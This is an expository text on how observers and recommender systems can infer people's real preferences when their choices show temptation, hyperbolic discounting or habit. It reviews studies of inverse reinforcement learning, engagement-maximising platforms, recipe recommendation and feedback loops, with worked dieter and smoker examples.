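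Their third measure uses only the foods on which the two choices agree. Suppose a customer can have two foods out of apples, salad, biscuits and crisps. She orders apples and salad, then swaps the salad for crisps at the door. She chose apples both times and biscuits neither time. Bernheim and Rangel, in later work on judging welfare when choices conflict, would conclude that apples are better for her than biscuits and leave salad and crisps unranked. Sadoff and colleagues go further and infer from her consistent preference for apples over biscuits that she seems to value fruit and vegetables more than sweets and snacks, so the salad was probably worth more to her than the crisps. By this measure, half of the customers who swapped ended up with a worse basket.

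The choice of measure changes how many people a ban on swaps would harm. Sadoff and colleagues estimate that if everyone had to keep their original order, about 15% of customers would be worse off by the advance values and about 30% by the doorstep values. Some people can be worse off even by the advance values because the method treats part of every order as random error. Applying the rule only to customers whose swaps looked like mistakes on the third measure would affect about a fifth of all customers and leave between 0.2% and 7% worse off, depending on which values are used.

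That compromise is attractive for groceries, because most people's earlier and later choices agree about most foods. But it rests on a judgement that the cases where those choices agree should settle the cases where they conflict. The woman with anorexia refuses food when she plans her meals and, on nearly every day, when she sits down to eat, so this rule would count the evening she ate the sandwich as her mistake.

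## Inferring the preference and the weakness together

An observer that leaves the dieter's impatience out of its model of her behaviour gets her preference wrong, so the obvious fix is to include it. But the observer doesn't know beforehand whether she is impatient, or how much, and has to infer this from the same record it uses to infer her preferences. Evans and colleagues showed how to do this for hyperbolic discounting. Other researchers have tried to learn people's weaknesses from data instead of specifying them by hand.

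Many combinations of what people want and how they choose can explain the same behaviour, so each of these methods needs an assumption to select one. If that assumption is false, the method can infer that a smoker who wants to quit prefers to smoke, or the reverse, and it can make the same kind of error with dieters.

### Comparing candidate people

Ordinary IRL compares candidate reward functions. Evans and colleagues compare candidate people, each with a reward function $R$, beliefs about the world $b$, a type $Y$ (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), an impatience $k$ and a noise parameter $\alpha$. The observer first scores each candidate with the same Bayesian calculation as before, putting the whole person in place of the reward function:

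$$P(R,b,Y,k,\alpha \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R,b,Y,k,\alpha)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i,R,b,Y,k,\alpha).$$

It then adds up the scores of all the candidates who share a preference, such as salads over donuts, however impatient or noisy they are.

Suppose there are only two candidates. One is a donut lover who doesn't discount and for whom the donut is ahead of the vegetarian meal by 1 point wherever she orders. The other is the dieter with a $k$ of 1, for whom the donut is ahead by 1 point at the counter but the meal is ahead by two-thirds of a point at her desk. Both take the donut on 73% of days at the counter, so a year of lunches there doesn't change the probability the observer assigns to each candidate.

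Then the observer sees ten orders from the desk, seven for the meal and three for the donut. These orders are about 54 times as likely if she is the dieter as if she is the other candidate. An observer who started out thinking the two candidates equally likely is now 98% sure that she is the dieter and prefers the meal.

All of these orders would also fit a woman with consistent preferences who likes donuts better when she is at the counter, so only the prior can separate her from the dieter. An observer who finds such a taste odd will give that explanation a low prior probability.

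Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over a limited range for each part of the description and did the calculation exactly on a grid of possible values. They wrote each type of person as a short computer program in a language that can automatically infer a program's inputs from its output. A researcher can add another bias by changing only the program.

### A walk to lunch

Their main example is a walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The grid has a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. One branch is slightly nearer to the start, and the shortest route to the cafe goes past the other. Alice, the naive diner described earlier, stops at the farther branch, and Beth, the sophisticated one, takes a longer route to avoid it.

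The two women use almost the same formula. From where she stands, each values an action that she will take after a delay of $d$ steps at

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big].$$

Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their next action, $a'$. Alice assumes she will still discount from the present, so she predicts $a'$ with the delay set at $d+1$. Beth knows she will start counting again from zero when the time comes, so she predicts $a'$ with the delay set at 0. Both actually choose with the delay at 0, so only Beth predicts her own choice correctly.

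Alice's walk is hard to explain if her preferences are consistent. She would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a donut, and kept walking to the cafe if she wanted a vegetarian lunch. The observer therefore infers that her choices are either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

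The dieter's lunches show how narrow this range can be. Her donut still gives +10 immediately and −8 later, for a total of 2, and the meal's immediate reward is still 2, but the observer doesn't know the meal's delayed reward. Without noise, she plans to have the meal and then switches to the donut only if the meal's total reward lies in a range that depends on her impatience.

| Her impatience, $k$ | Total reward of the meal if she switches |
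|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 4.7 and 6 |
| 1 | Between 6 and 10 |
| 2 | Between 7.3 and 18 |

At each of these levels of impatience, the meal is better for her than the donut. But a moderate liking for the meal with mild impatience produces the same switch as a strong liking with severe impatience. Evans and colleagues found a similar balance in Beth's case. If the cafe were worth very little to her, she would have gone straight for a donut, and if it were worth a lot compared with her impatience, she could have safely taken the short route.

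A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose the Noodle Shop along the way is closed, and the observer isn't sure whether she knew. She might have been avoiding the donuts, or she might have gone out for noodles and settled for the cafe. If the observer thinks she believed the shop was open, her walk fits best with a strong liking for noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the observer can't tell from her walk how much she likes them.

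### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In another example, the observer sees the same person end up at a donut shop twice and take Beth's long route to the Vegetarian Cafe once. The calculation still gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

Someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to make the detour, but someone who preferred the cafe and had trouble with temptation might make it when he could and still end up with a donut on other days. An observer who doesn't allow for inconsistency over time concludes that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise, so the observer can make only vague predictions about where he will eat next.

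A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1. The probability is higher if the observer starts out thinking that very noisy behaviour is unlikely, so it depends partly on a prior that three walks can barely test. At these odds, an assistant would have a reason to ask him before ordering donuts, but no good reason to hide donuts from him.

To choose between explanations, the method assumes that people's consistent mistakes come from hyperbolic discounting or false beliefs, and that the rest is noise. If the man likes walking down the longer street, an observer who places rewards only at restaurants must find another explanation for his detour, and may conclude that he is struggling to eat less when he is content to eat donuts. If he is tempted and resisting takes effort, as in Peysakhovich's model, hyperbolic discounting is the wrong explanation and the inferred rewards may be wrong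 too.

### Comparing the inferences with people's judgements

Nobody can look up an invented diner's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues asked people what they thought the diner preferred. They reasoned that people have a lot of practice working out what others want, at least in familiar situations like lunch.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They had already seen the same diner walk to the Vegetarian Cafe twice, and they knew the diner had accurate information about the restaurants. They then used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate four explanations taken from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

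In the second experiment, people saw one walk, without the earlier trips to the cafe, and nobody told them what the diner knew. This time the two donut shops could also differ in quality, and the Noodle Shop on Beth's route was closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Evans and colleagues matched the common explanations to conditions in their model.

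| What people suggested | What it means in the model |
|---|---|
| He didn't know that the nearer Donut Store was open | He gives it less than a 15% chance of being open |
| He thought the Noodle Shop was open | He gives it more than an 85% chance of being open |
| He likes the further Donut Store better | Its reward is higher than the nearer one's |
| He gave in to temptation, or took steps to avoid it | He is a naive or a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter |

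False beliefs and ordinary preferences now ranked above temptation, both in people's explanations and in the calculation. In the calculation, this is because even a naive hyperbolic discounter makes Alice's walk only if the rewards fall in a narrow range, so knowing that someone is naive doesn't make the walk very likely. Someone who didn't know the nearer shop was open would go to the further one under many more combinations of rewards.

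This caution is sensible, but it limits what an assistant could learn from a single lapse. If the only evidence is that a man bought cigarettes at an unusual shop, the likelier explanations are that the shop was cheaper or that he didn't know about a closer one. Temptation becomes the better explanation when there is already some evidence of what he was trying to do.

The third experiment showed 50 people the walks that ended in two donuts and one vegetarian meal. 54% of the people thought the diner preferred the cafe, close to the calculated 0.59. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but that is about one standard error for a sample of 50. A 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%. The result therefore doesn't show that most people would think the diner preferred the cafe, and we would expect a similar result if everyone had guessed. It does count against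 the idea that people infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, because then nearly everyone should have said donuts.

Agreement with human judges is useful evidence about the assumptions people make. An observer has to get these assumptions from somewhere, and if an assistant shared ours, we could at least understand its mistakes. But Alice doesn't exist, so the judges could not have been right or wrong about what she wanted. They may also share a prejudice. Someone who thinks everybody ought to prefer vegetables to donuts will see temptation whenever a person eats a donut, and Caplan would say that people misjudge drinkers in exactly this way. A version with two equally respectable restaurants would be a fairer test. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

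### When a weakness makes the inference easier

Chan and colleagues found that a person's biases often make their preferences easier to infer, provided the observer knows exactly what the biases are. The researchers had expected the biases to make inference harder, even for such an observer.

They gave the observer the correct behavioural model for each simulated person and measured its error by log loss. This is zero if the observer is certain of the true reward function and grows as the observer gives it a lower probability. In small random decision problems, every kind of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person. The advantage was larger after the observer had seen 30 actions than after 3.

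Biased people may behave differently when their rewards differ, in situations where rational people would behave the same way. In one grid of icy squares, a rational walker always goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square offers a reward of 1 or nothing. A short-sighted walker goes to the nearer square if it has any reward. An observer can therefore learn something about the smaller reward from the short-sighted walker's route, but not from the rational walker's.

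The effect was clear in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, where guessing among four equally likely answers gives a log loss of 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the rewards were, so the observer learned almost nothing, and its loss was 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. The observer's loss then fell to 0.69, which is equivalent to ruling out two of the four possibilities.

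A lapse can be informative in the same way. If a perfectly consistent woman chose the meal over a donut worth 2, the observer would learn only that the meal was worth more than 2 to her. When the dieter plans to have the meal but then takes the donut, an observer who knows that her $k$ is 1 learns that the meal is worth between 6 and 10.

However, the observer has to know the right $k$. With a $k$ of 2, the same switch would put the meal between 7.3 and 18 (see the earlier table). Chan and colleagues say that making use of someone's irrationality requires a precise model of it, although a rough model is often better than assuming noisy rationality. Their version of hyperbolic discounting also differs slightly from the dieter's. It ties the discount to the size of the rewards ahead, so delay matters only indirectly, and it may not reproduce the switch from plan to temptation that makes her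 case informative.

### Learning weaknesses from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and real people have many at once. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah and others, 2019) presents two algorithms for learning the biases instead of assuming them. In one of these, as Schwarzer and colleagues describe it, the researchers start with simulated people whose rewards and behaviour they know. They train a neural network to predict the behaviour from the rewards, so the network learns to reproduce whatever mistakes those people make. To infer a new person's rewards, they adjust a guess at the rewards until the network's prediction matches that person's behaviour.

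According to Chan and colleagues, inferring the preference and the weakness together improved only slightly on assuming noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed the small gain to the neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation.

Schwarzer and colleagues' network infers rewards directly, without a planner. On the grid problems Shah and colleagues used, with six kinds of biased walker and a noisy version of each, it did at least as well as the earlier algorithm in every case and came close to a perfect score.

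They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one set of demonstrations, the arm always reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme version was the mirror image of the right one. An observer who assumed rationality would learn to go to exactly the wrong spot. The network had been trained on other arms that made the same error with known goals, so it could correct for the error and infer the right spot. In another test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the destination. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. Robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and ordinary imitation methods scored 0 or less.

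The network needed many examples. The gesture result used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. In a harder version of the pick-up task, where the arm circled around a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with that much data but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations each. When the labelled situations didn't cover everything a robot might try, the robot sometimes found ways to earn the inferred reward without doing the task.

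A method that learns biases from examples selects one reward function by assuming that new people make the same mistakes as the people in the examples. When they don't, its estimates can be wrong. Suppose that, among the people in the training examples who choose a donut over a meal on 73% of days, 80% are dieters, for whom the donut is 6 points worse than the meal, and 20% are donut lovers, for whom it is 1 point better. The best estimate any method can make from this record is the average gap, −4.6, for everyone. If the system is then used in a town where only 20% of the people with this record are dieters, the average gap should be −0.4, but the system will still estimate −4.6 and steer many people who prefer the donut toward the meal.

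Researchers also need a source for the known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues mention a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. Few people would object to that assumption, but Caplan and Alexander disagree about the corresponding one for cigarettes. Researchers could instead pay people to play a game with rewards the researchers set, but they would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes in the game as they do when deciding whether to smoke.

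### Inferring the discount curve from known rewards

If the rewards are known, an observer can also infer how someone discounts the future. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes a method that uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The person switches when the second action becomes worth more to them than the first, so at that moment the two must be worth the same. The method searches for the discount curve that makes the two values as close as possible at all the recorded switches.

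They tested it on two simulated problems, one about spending or investing an income and the other about moving along a line towards a small nearby reward or a larger distant one. In both, the best-fitting curves were close to the true one, even though they had added noise to the switching times. They planned to try it on people later.

Their simulated people discount hyperbolically for a reason that has nothing to do with weakness. Each faces a constant risk of losing the future rewards but doesn't know how large the risk is. Averaging over the possible risks gives a reward at time $t$ the weight

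$$S(t) = \frac{1}{(1+t/c)^m},$$

where $c$ and $m$ describe the person's initial beliefs about the risk. With $m=1$ and $c=1/k$, this is the dieter's discount curve. But as time passes and nothing goes wrong, the person decides that the risk is probably low and becomes more patient. In the investment problem, they spend their income at first and start saving later. The dieter becomes less patient as the donut gets closer.

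Schultheis and colleagues measure time from a fixed start, so their simulated people carry out the plan they would have made at the beginning. They resemble Skalse and Abate's resolute agents and don't lapse. To apply the method to people who do lapse, a researcher would have to add the naive or sophisticated planning that Evans and colleagues use.

Knowing the rewards is the crucial assumption here. If an observer knows the dieter's rewards and sees that she values the donut 1 point above the meal at the counter, it can solve

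$$8 - 14w = 1,$$

where $w$ is the weight she gives to a reward one step later. The donut's immediate reward is 8 higher than the meal's, and its delayed reward is 14 lower. The answer is $w = 1/2$, so $k = 1$. But suppose the observer thinks that the donut costs her only 4 points in the afternoon instead of 8. The equation becomes $8 - 10w = 1$, which gives $w = 0.7$ and a $k$ of about 0.43. The observer would have mistaken part of her impatience for a milder afternoon.

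### Foresight that changes with the situation

Some recent work allows a person's weakness to vary from moment to moment, as it does in theories of cues. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Its method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate network then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

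They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. On trips held back from training, a standard IRL method correctly predicted 55% of the pedestrians' actions and 63% of the drivers'. The new method predicted 65% and 72%. A version in which foresight could change only from trip to trip fell in between, which suggests that changes in foresight within a trip matter.

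The new method predicted actions better than the standard method, but the two inferred similar rewards, with a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Two runs of the new method on the same people agreed only slightly better with each other. A third method, which imitated people without inferring any rewards, predicted their actions better still (69% and 79%). So we can't conclude from the accuracy figures that allowing for foresight brought the inferred rewards closer to what the participants wanted.

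Kim and colleagues checked the inferred foresight against questionnaires. Pedestrians whose foresight varied less tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for task performance. Impulsive drivers' foresight changed more when they came up behind another car. That correlation was stronger (0.42 after the same adjustment), but the measured change in foresight is hard to rely on because it varied a lot when the researchers retrained the model.

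The method selects a reward function by assuming that people's rewards stay the same and only their foresight changes. If cigarettes are more enjoyable at the pub, an observer using this assumption might mistake the extra pleasure for short-sightedness. The drivers' planners also had horizons of only 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, while a smoker who thinks about lung cancer has to look decades ahead.

Kim and colleagues also cite *Estimating Cognitive Biases with Attention-Aware Inverse Planning* (Banerjee and others, 2025), which infers biases in attention from behaviour. This work may be closer to addiction, because in one version of Bernheim and Rangel's theory cues work by capturing attention.

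### People who are still learning what they like

Someone's early choices may be mistakes because they haven't yet found out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommender that treated the early choices as settled preferences would infer the wrong tastes. The paper consists of theorems and has no experiments.

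Abdel Sadek and colleagues first suppose only that the person's regret, averaged over all their choices so far, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that whatever they did last is best. But it can't learn how much they like the other options. Someone who orders lentil soup every day from the beginning might love it or might like everything on the menu equally, and they would have nothing to regret either way.

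The observer can learn more if the person is noisily rational about their current guess at the rewards and that guess gradually becomes accurate. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option and takes logarithms, much as in the first donut example. The person's early mistakes slowly lose their influence on the estimate. If the person learns at a typical rate, watching a hundred times as many choices cuts the observer's average error roughly tenfold.

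All of this assumes that the person eventually learns to choose what they prefer. That is reasonable for films, and for a new dieter finding out which vegetables she can stand. But a naive smoker who always plans to quit tomorrow makes the same mistake on the thousandth day as on the first. An observer who treated him as a learner would take his long record of smoking as the result of careful experiment, and would become more confident that he wanted to smoke. If he did quit, the rule of trusting his latest choice would give the right answer immediately, whereas the counting method would take years to reach it.

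### Separating preferences from habits in language models

Researchers have also applied joint inference to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, such as sharing a limited resource. They instructed the models to act as people with 24 different sets of priorities, such as caring a lot about the environment.

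For each system and persona, they estimated how much weight its choices gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated how its choices departed from the best way to pursue those aims. The departures included discounting the future, sometimes planning only one step ahead, choosing inconsistently, repeating the previous action, and occasionally ignoring the options' value.

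A model that allowed for imperfect choice predicted held-out decisions better than one that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in the others with some success. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not reliably predict what the systems did in the games. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, though the match varied between systems and games.

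The instructions make this a better test than most because they show independently what each system was supposed to value, though a system may fail to adopt the priorities it was given. The split between preference and habit still depends on the form the researchers chose for each. The term for repeating the previous action would be useful for modeling a smoker who lights up automatically, but it might attribute the contented glutton's tenth donut to habit when he was looking forward to it.

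### What a test on real dieters could show

None of these experiments used records of real eating, smoking or drinking. The researchers chose the rewards for the invented diners and simulated walkers, and the people on the simulated roads were not fighting a temptation they wanted to overcome.

Chan and colleagues explain why a direct test is difficult. Researchers could ask people to report their true rewards and see whether a method recovers them from behaviour, but they would have to assume that the reports were accurate. If the reports were wrong, a method that reproduced them would look successful when it wasn't.

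Researchers could run a less ambitious test with data like those from the snack and grocery experiments. They could fit the candidates to what people choose in advance and at the last moment, then see which candidate predicts whether people pay to restrict themselves. Of the candidates above, only a sophisticated dieter would have a reason to pay. If someone refused, the observer couldn't tell whether she was a naive dieter, the donut lover, or the woman who likes donuts more at the counter.

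## Recommender systems that learn from what people consume

Most recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos, products or meals to show someone first, predict what a person will click, order or watch, and rank the options accordingly. They don't run IRL, but like IRL they treat repeated use as evidence of what a person wants. If a woman buys crisps every evening, a shopping app will put crisps at the top of her screen, and its designers will usually count each sale as a sign that they are serving her well.

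Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a simplified version of the formula that a social media platform might use to score a post. It gives the probability of a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and expected viewing time a weight of 4. The formula also subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, but it has no term for whether the user, on reflection, would want to see the post. Brown argues that such systems frustrate people's desires about their own desires, in Frankfurt's sense, because behaviour gives too little information about those higher-order desires.

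### The guest and the bowl of crisps

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) introduce their model of online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that somebody will take it away. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them, not from greed.

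A user in the model views one item after another. Each item is worth $\bar v$ to her reflective system until that system has had enough, and nothing afterwards. The chance that it still wants more after any given item is $q$. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Meanwhile, each item has a probability $p$ of appealing to her impulsive system, in which case she goes on to the next one whether or not her reflective system wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The average number of items she views, $T$, and her average net benefit, $S$, are

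$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Through her reflective system, she knows how visits tend to go, and she stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

For example, let $\bar v = 4$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and suppose the platform makes its content increasingly moreish without changing anything else.

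| Moreishness, $p$ | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9375 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

The platform can measure only the middle column, so each change looks like an improvement until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit.

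More data on session lengths wouldn't help, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't change how likely a session of any given length is. A user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ and a user with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$ both view 6 items on average, and no one could tell them apart even with a complete record of their session lengths. Yet the first user's average benefit is 14 and the second's is 2.

Platforms need not make everything as dull as possible, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better. If the value of an item in the example were $4 + p$, the user would be best off with a $p$ of about 0.55. Maximising engagement is nearly harmless when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

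A platform could check whether it is serving salad or crisps by asking users how long they meant to stay. If a user says she meant to view 5 items but the log shows she views 9 on average, the 4 extra items imply a $p$ of 0.8. Surveys after each session could also show whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. Both methods rely on honest, accurate answers. The model also treats the reflective system's preferences as the real ones and assumes that this system can predict the impulsive one. A naive user, whose reflective system can't make that prediction, would keep coming back to a platform that made her worse off.

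### Telling temptation from benefit

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to estimate an item's benefit by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. For a given user, each item has an enrichment value $u$, which measures whatever the user genuinely wants from it, and a temptation value $v$. The user chooses the item with the highest value of $\lambda_C u + (1-\lambda_C)v$, then rates it according to $\lambda_F u + (1-\lambda_F)v$. The crucial assumption is that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, meaning that people give more weight to enrichment when rating an item than when choosing it.

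With $\lambda_C = 1/4$ and $\lambda_F = 3/4$, which are typical values in their simulations, two invented videos might score as follows.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The user picks the cat video but rates the documentary higher. A system given the two weights could infer the first two columns from the last two.

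Only the assumption about the weights determines which column represents enrichment and which represents temptation. Swapping the two columns, along with the two weights, leaves every score the same. The user would then be someone who benefits from light entertainment and gives documentaries high ratings because she likes to think of herself as serious. Anwar and colleagues' assumption is plausible, since rating something usually involves more thought than clicking on it. But it is an assumption about people that their clicks and ratings can't confirm, like those in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems.

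Knowing what is most enriching also isn't enough to make a good recommendation. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A recommender therefore has to consider what someone will do if the recommendation doesn't appeal. If the user above is about to gamble online, the cat video may be better because it will keep her from gambling. If she is about to study for an exam, the documentary may be better because she will ignore it and study.

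Anwar and colleagues assume that the platform can learn from surveys how enriching people's other options are on average, and that the appeal of those options follows a bell curve. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method gave users more enrichment than systems that relied on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. It also did best in a test with real film ratings, but that result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had to simulate the clicks and measured success in a simulation built from their own model's estimates.

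*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at whether people come back. Something merely gratifying may bring a user back for a short while, whereas something useful keeps doing so. If so, a platform can tell the two apart by how quickly their effects on later visits fade. This might work for news or films, but it would fail badly for cigarettes, since a smoker may go back to the same shop for forty years while wishing he could stop.

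A third approach relies on the user to steer the recommender. In Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective system decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive system decides how long to continue. A user might want calm music while working but listen for longer than she intended once she starts on a favourite singer. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes whenever she starts on the singer and 10 minutes whenever she starts on calm music. A platform that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she refuses at least two-thirds of the time, and she loses some enjoyment with every refusal.

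Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead she plans. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while other users end up following the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, partly because other users really do prefer the singer and the system has to learn that she isn't one of them. Letting her signal her disapproval with a little extra effort, such as an additional click, can shorten the horizon a lot.

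The theory makes the separation possible by assuming that decisions to start are fully rational. That assumption would fit someone who opens a bag of crisps deliberately and then can't stop, but not a former smoker, whose lapse is the decision to light the first cigarette. The users who need to steer the system are also those who have trouble acting on long-term plans, so they are the least able to make the rational decisions the theory assumes.

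### How much phone use comes from self-control problems

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a field experiment to test for self-control problems. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour cut from average daily use of these apps over three weeks. Separately, they gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits, but did not pay them to use it.

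The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit. The limits tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This reduction, like the demand for commitment among smokers and drinkers, is evidence of a conflict between plans and behaviour.

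Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model with habits and temptation to the results, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The figure depends on the model's assumption that what people want in advance is their real preference. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use, so they may have been unusually keen to cut down. Even so, the estimate is more useful than a general claim that people are or aren't addicted to their phones. By this estimate, a platform that took all use as a sign of benefit would be wrong about nearly a third of it, though it would also be a mistake to treat the rest as a failure of willpower.

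### Recommending recipes

Christoph Trattner and David Elsweiler's *Investigating the Healthiness of Internet-Sourced Recipes* (2017) found that most recipes on the website Allrecipes were unhealthy by British and World Health Organization guidelines, and that users interacted most with the least healthy ones. Standard recommendation algorithms favour popular items, so on average they promoted unhealthy recipes too. Re-ranking the results to take health into account reduced the problem, though it worked better with some algorithms than others. The shortage of healthy recipes on the site also limited what re-ranking could achieve.

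This shows that a system trained on past behaviour can pass on an unhealthy pattern, but not why the pattern exists. The users may have been happy eating rich food, they may have been dieters who gave in to a tempting photograph, or they may not have known what was in the dishes. In another 2017 study, *Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation*, Elsweiler, Trattner and Morgan Harvey showed people pairs of similar recipes. The participants couldn't reliably tell which recipe had more fat, but on average they preferred the one that did. If someone who wants to eat less fat chooses the fattier recipe because she wrongly believes it has less, a clear label might help her more than a system that tries to protect her from temptation.

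Other systems also use people's stated goals. Yum-me, built by Longqi Yang and colleagues (2017), asks users about their dietary needs, learns their tastes from a quiz with pictures of food, and then looks for dishes that satisfy both. In a study with 60 people, users accepted its recommendations about 43% more often than those based on an ordinary survey of food preferences. So recommendations can be healthier and still appeal to users. But accepting a dish on a screen is similar to choosing a snack a week ahead, and many of the people in Amsterdam who ordered fruit changed their minds when the snacks arrived.

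### Learning from choices that the system has influenced

The IRL observers in earlier examples only watched. A recommender also changes what people see, and then learns from how they respond.

Suppose a canteen's ordering app gives more screen space to whichever lunch it infers the dieter prefers, and this adds half of the inferred gap to her log odds of choosing that lunch. At the counter, her log odds of choosing the donut start at 1, so she takes it on 73% of days. The next estimate is 1.5, and she takes the donut on 82% of days. The estimates approach 2, where she takes it on 88%. If she always orders from her desk instead, she starts by taking the donut on 34% of days and ends near 21%. Her rewards are identical in both cases. The app has strengthened a moderate lean and would record the result as a more confident estimate of her tastes.

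Some of the best evidence that such loops matter comes from a platform's attempt to get its users to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a week, it raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each of those users had received one.

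Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that the platform urged to go to bed, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, that group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

According to the researchers, the system had been showing some people too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced new data, and the system adjusted. Consistent with this, the users' feeds contained more games, anime and sport for weeks afterwards, and fewer videos about books and cars. Use of live streams, which the campaign's change to the ranking didn't affect, stayed the same.

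The experiment is good evidence that briefly changing what people see can have lasting effects on recommendations and behaviour. But the effect is surprisingly large. Only about 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the estimate implies that a single clip nearly doubled late-night use among those who saw it because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed, and it would be good for another platform to repeat the test.

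It also counts against the simplest account of feedback loops, in which a system only ever gives people more of what they already consume. Here the loop had been holding back content that people would watch, until a campaign from outside the loop corrected this. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match with users' true preferences. But they measured viewing, and the platform ran the campaign because it thought that viewing at 3 a.m. was bad for people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the same rise in viewing could come from content that is more valuable or from content that is more moreish. Someone would have had to ask the viewers the next morning to find out which it was.

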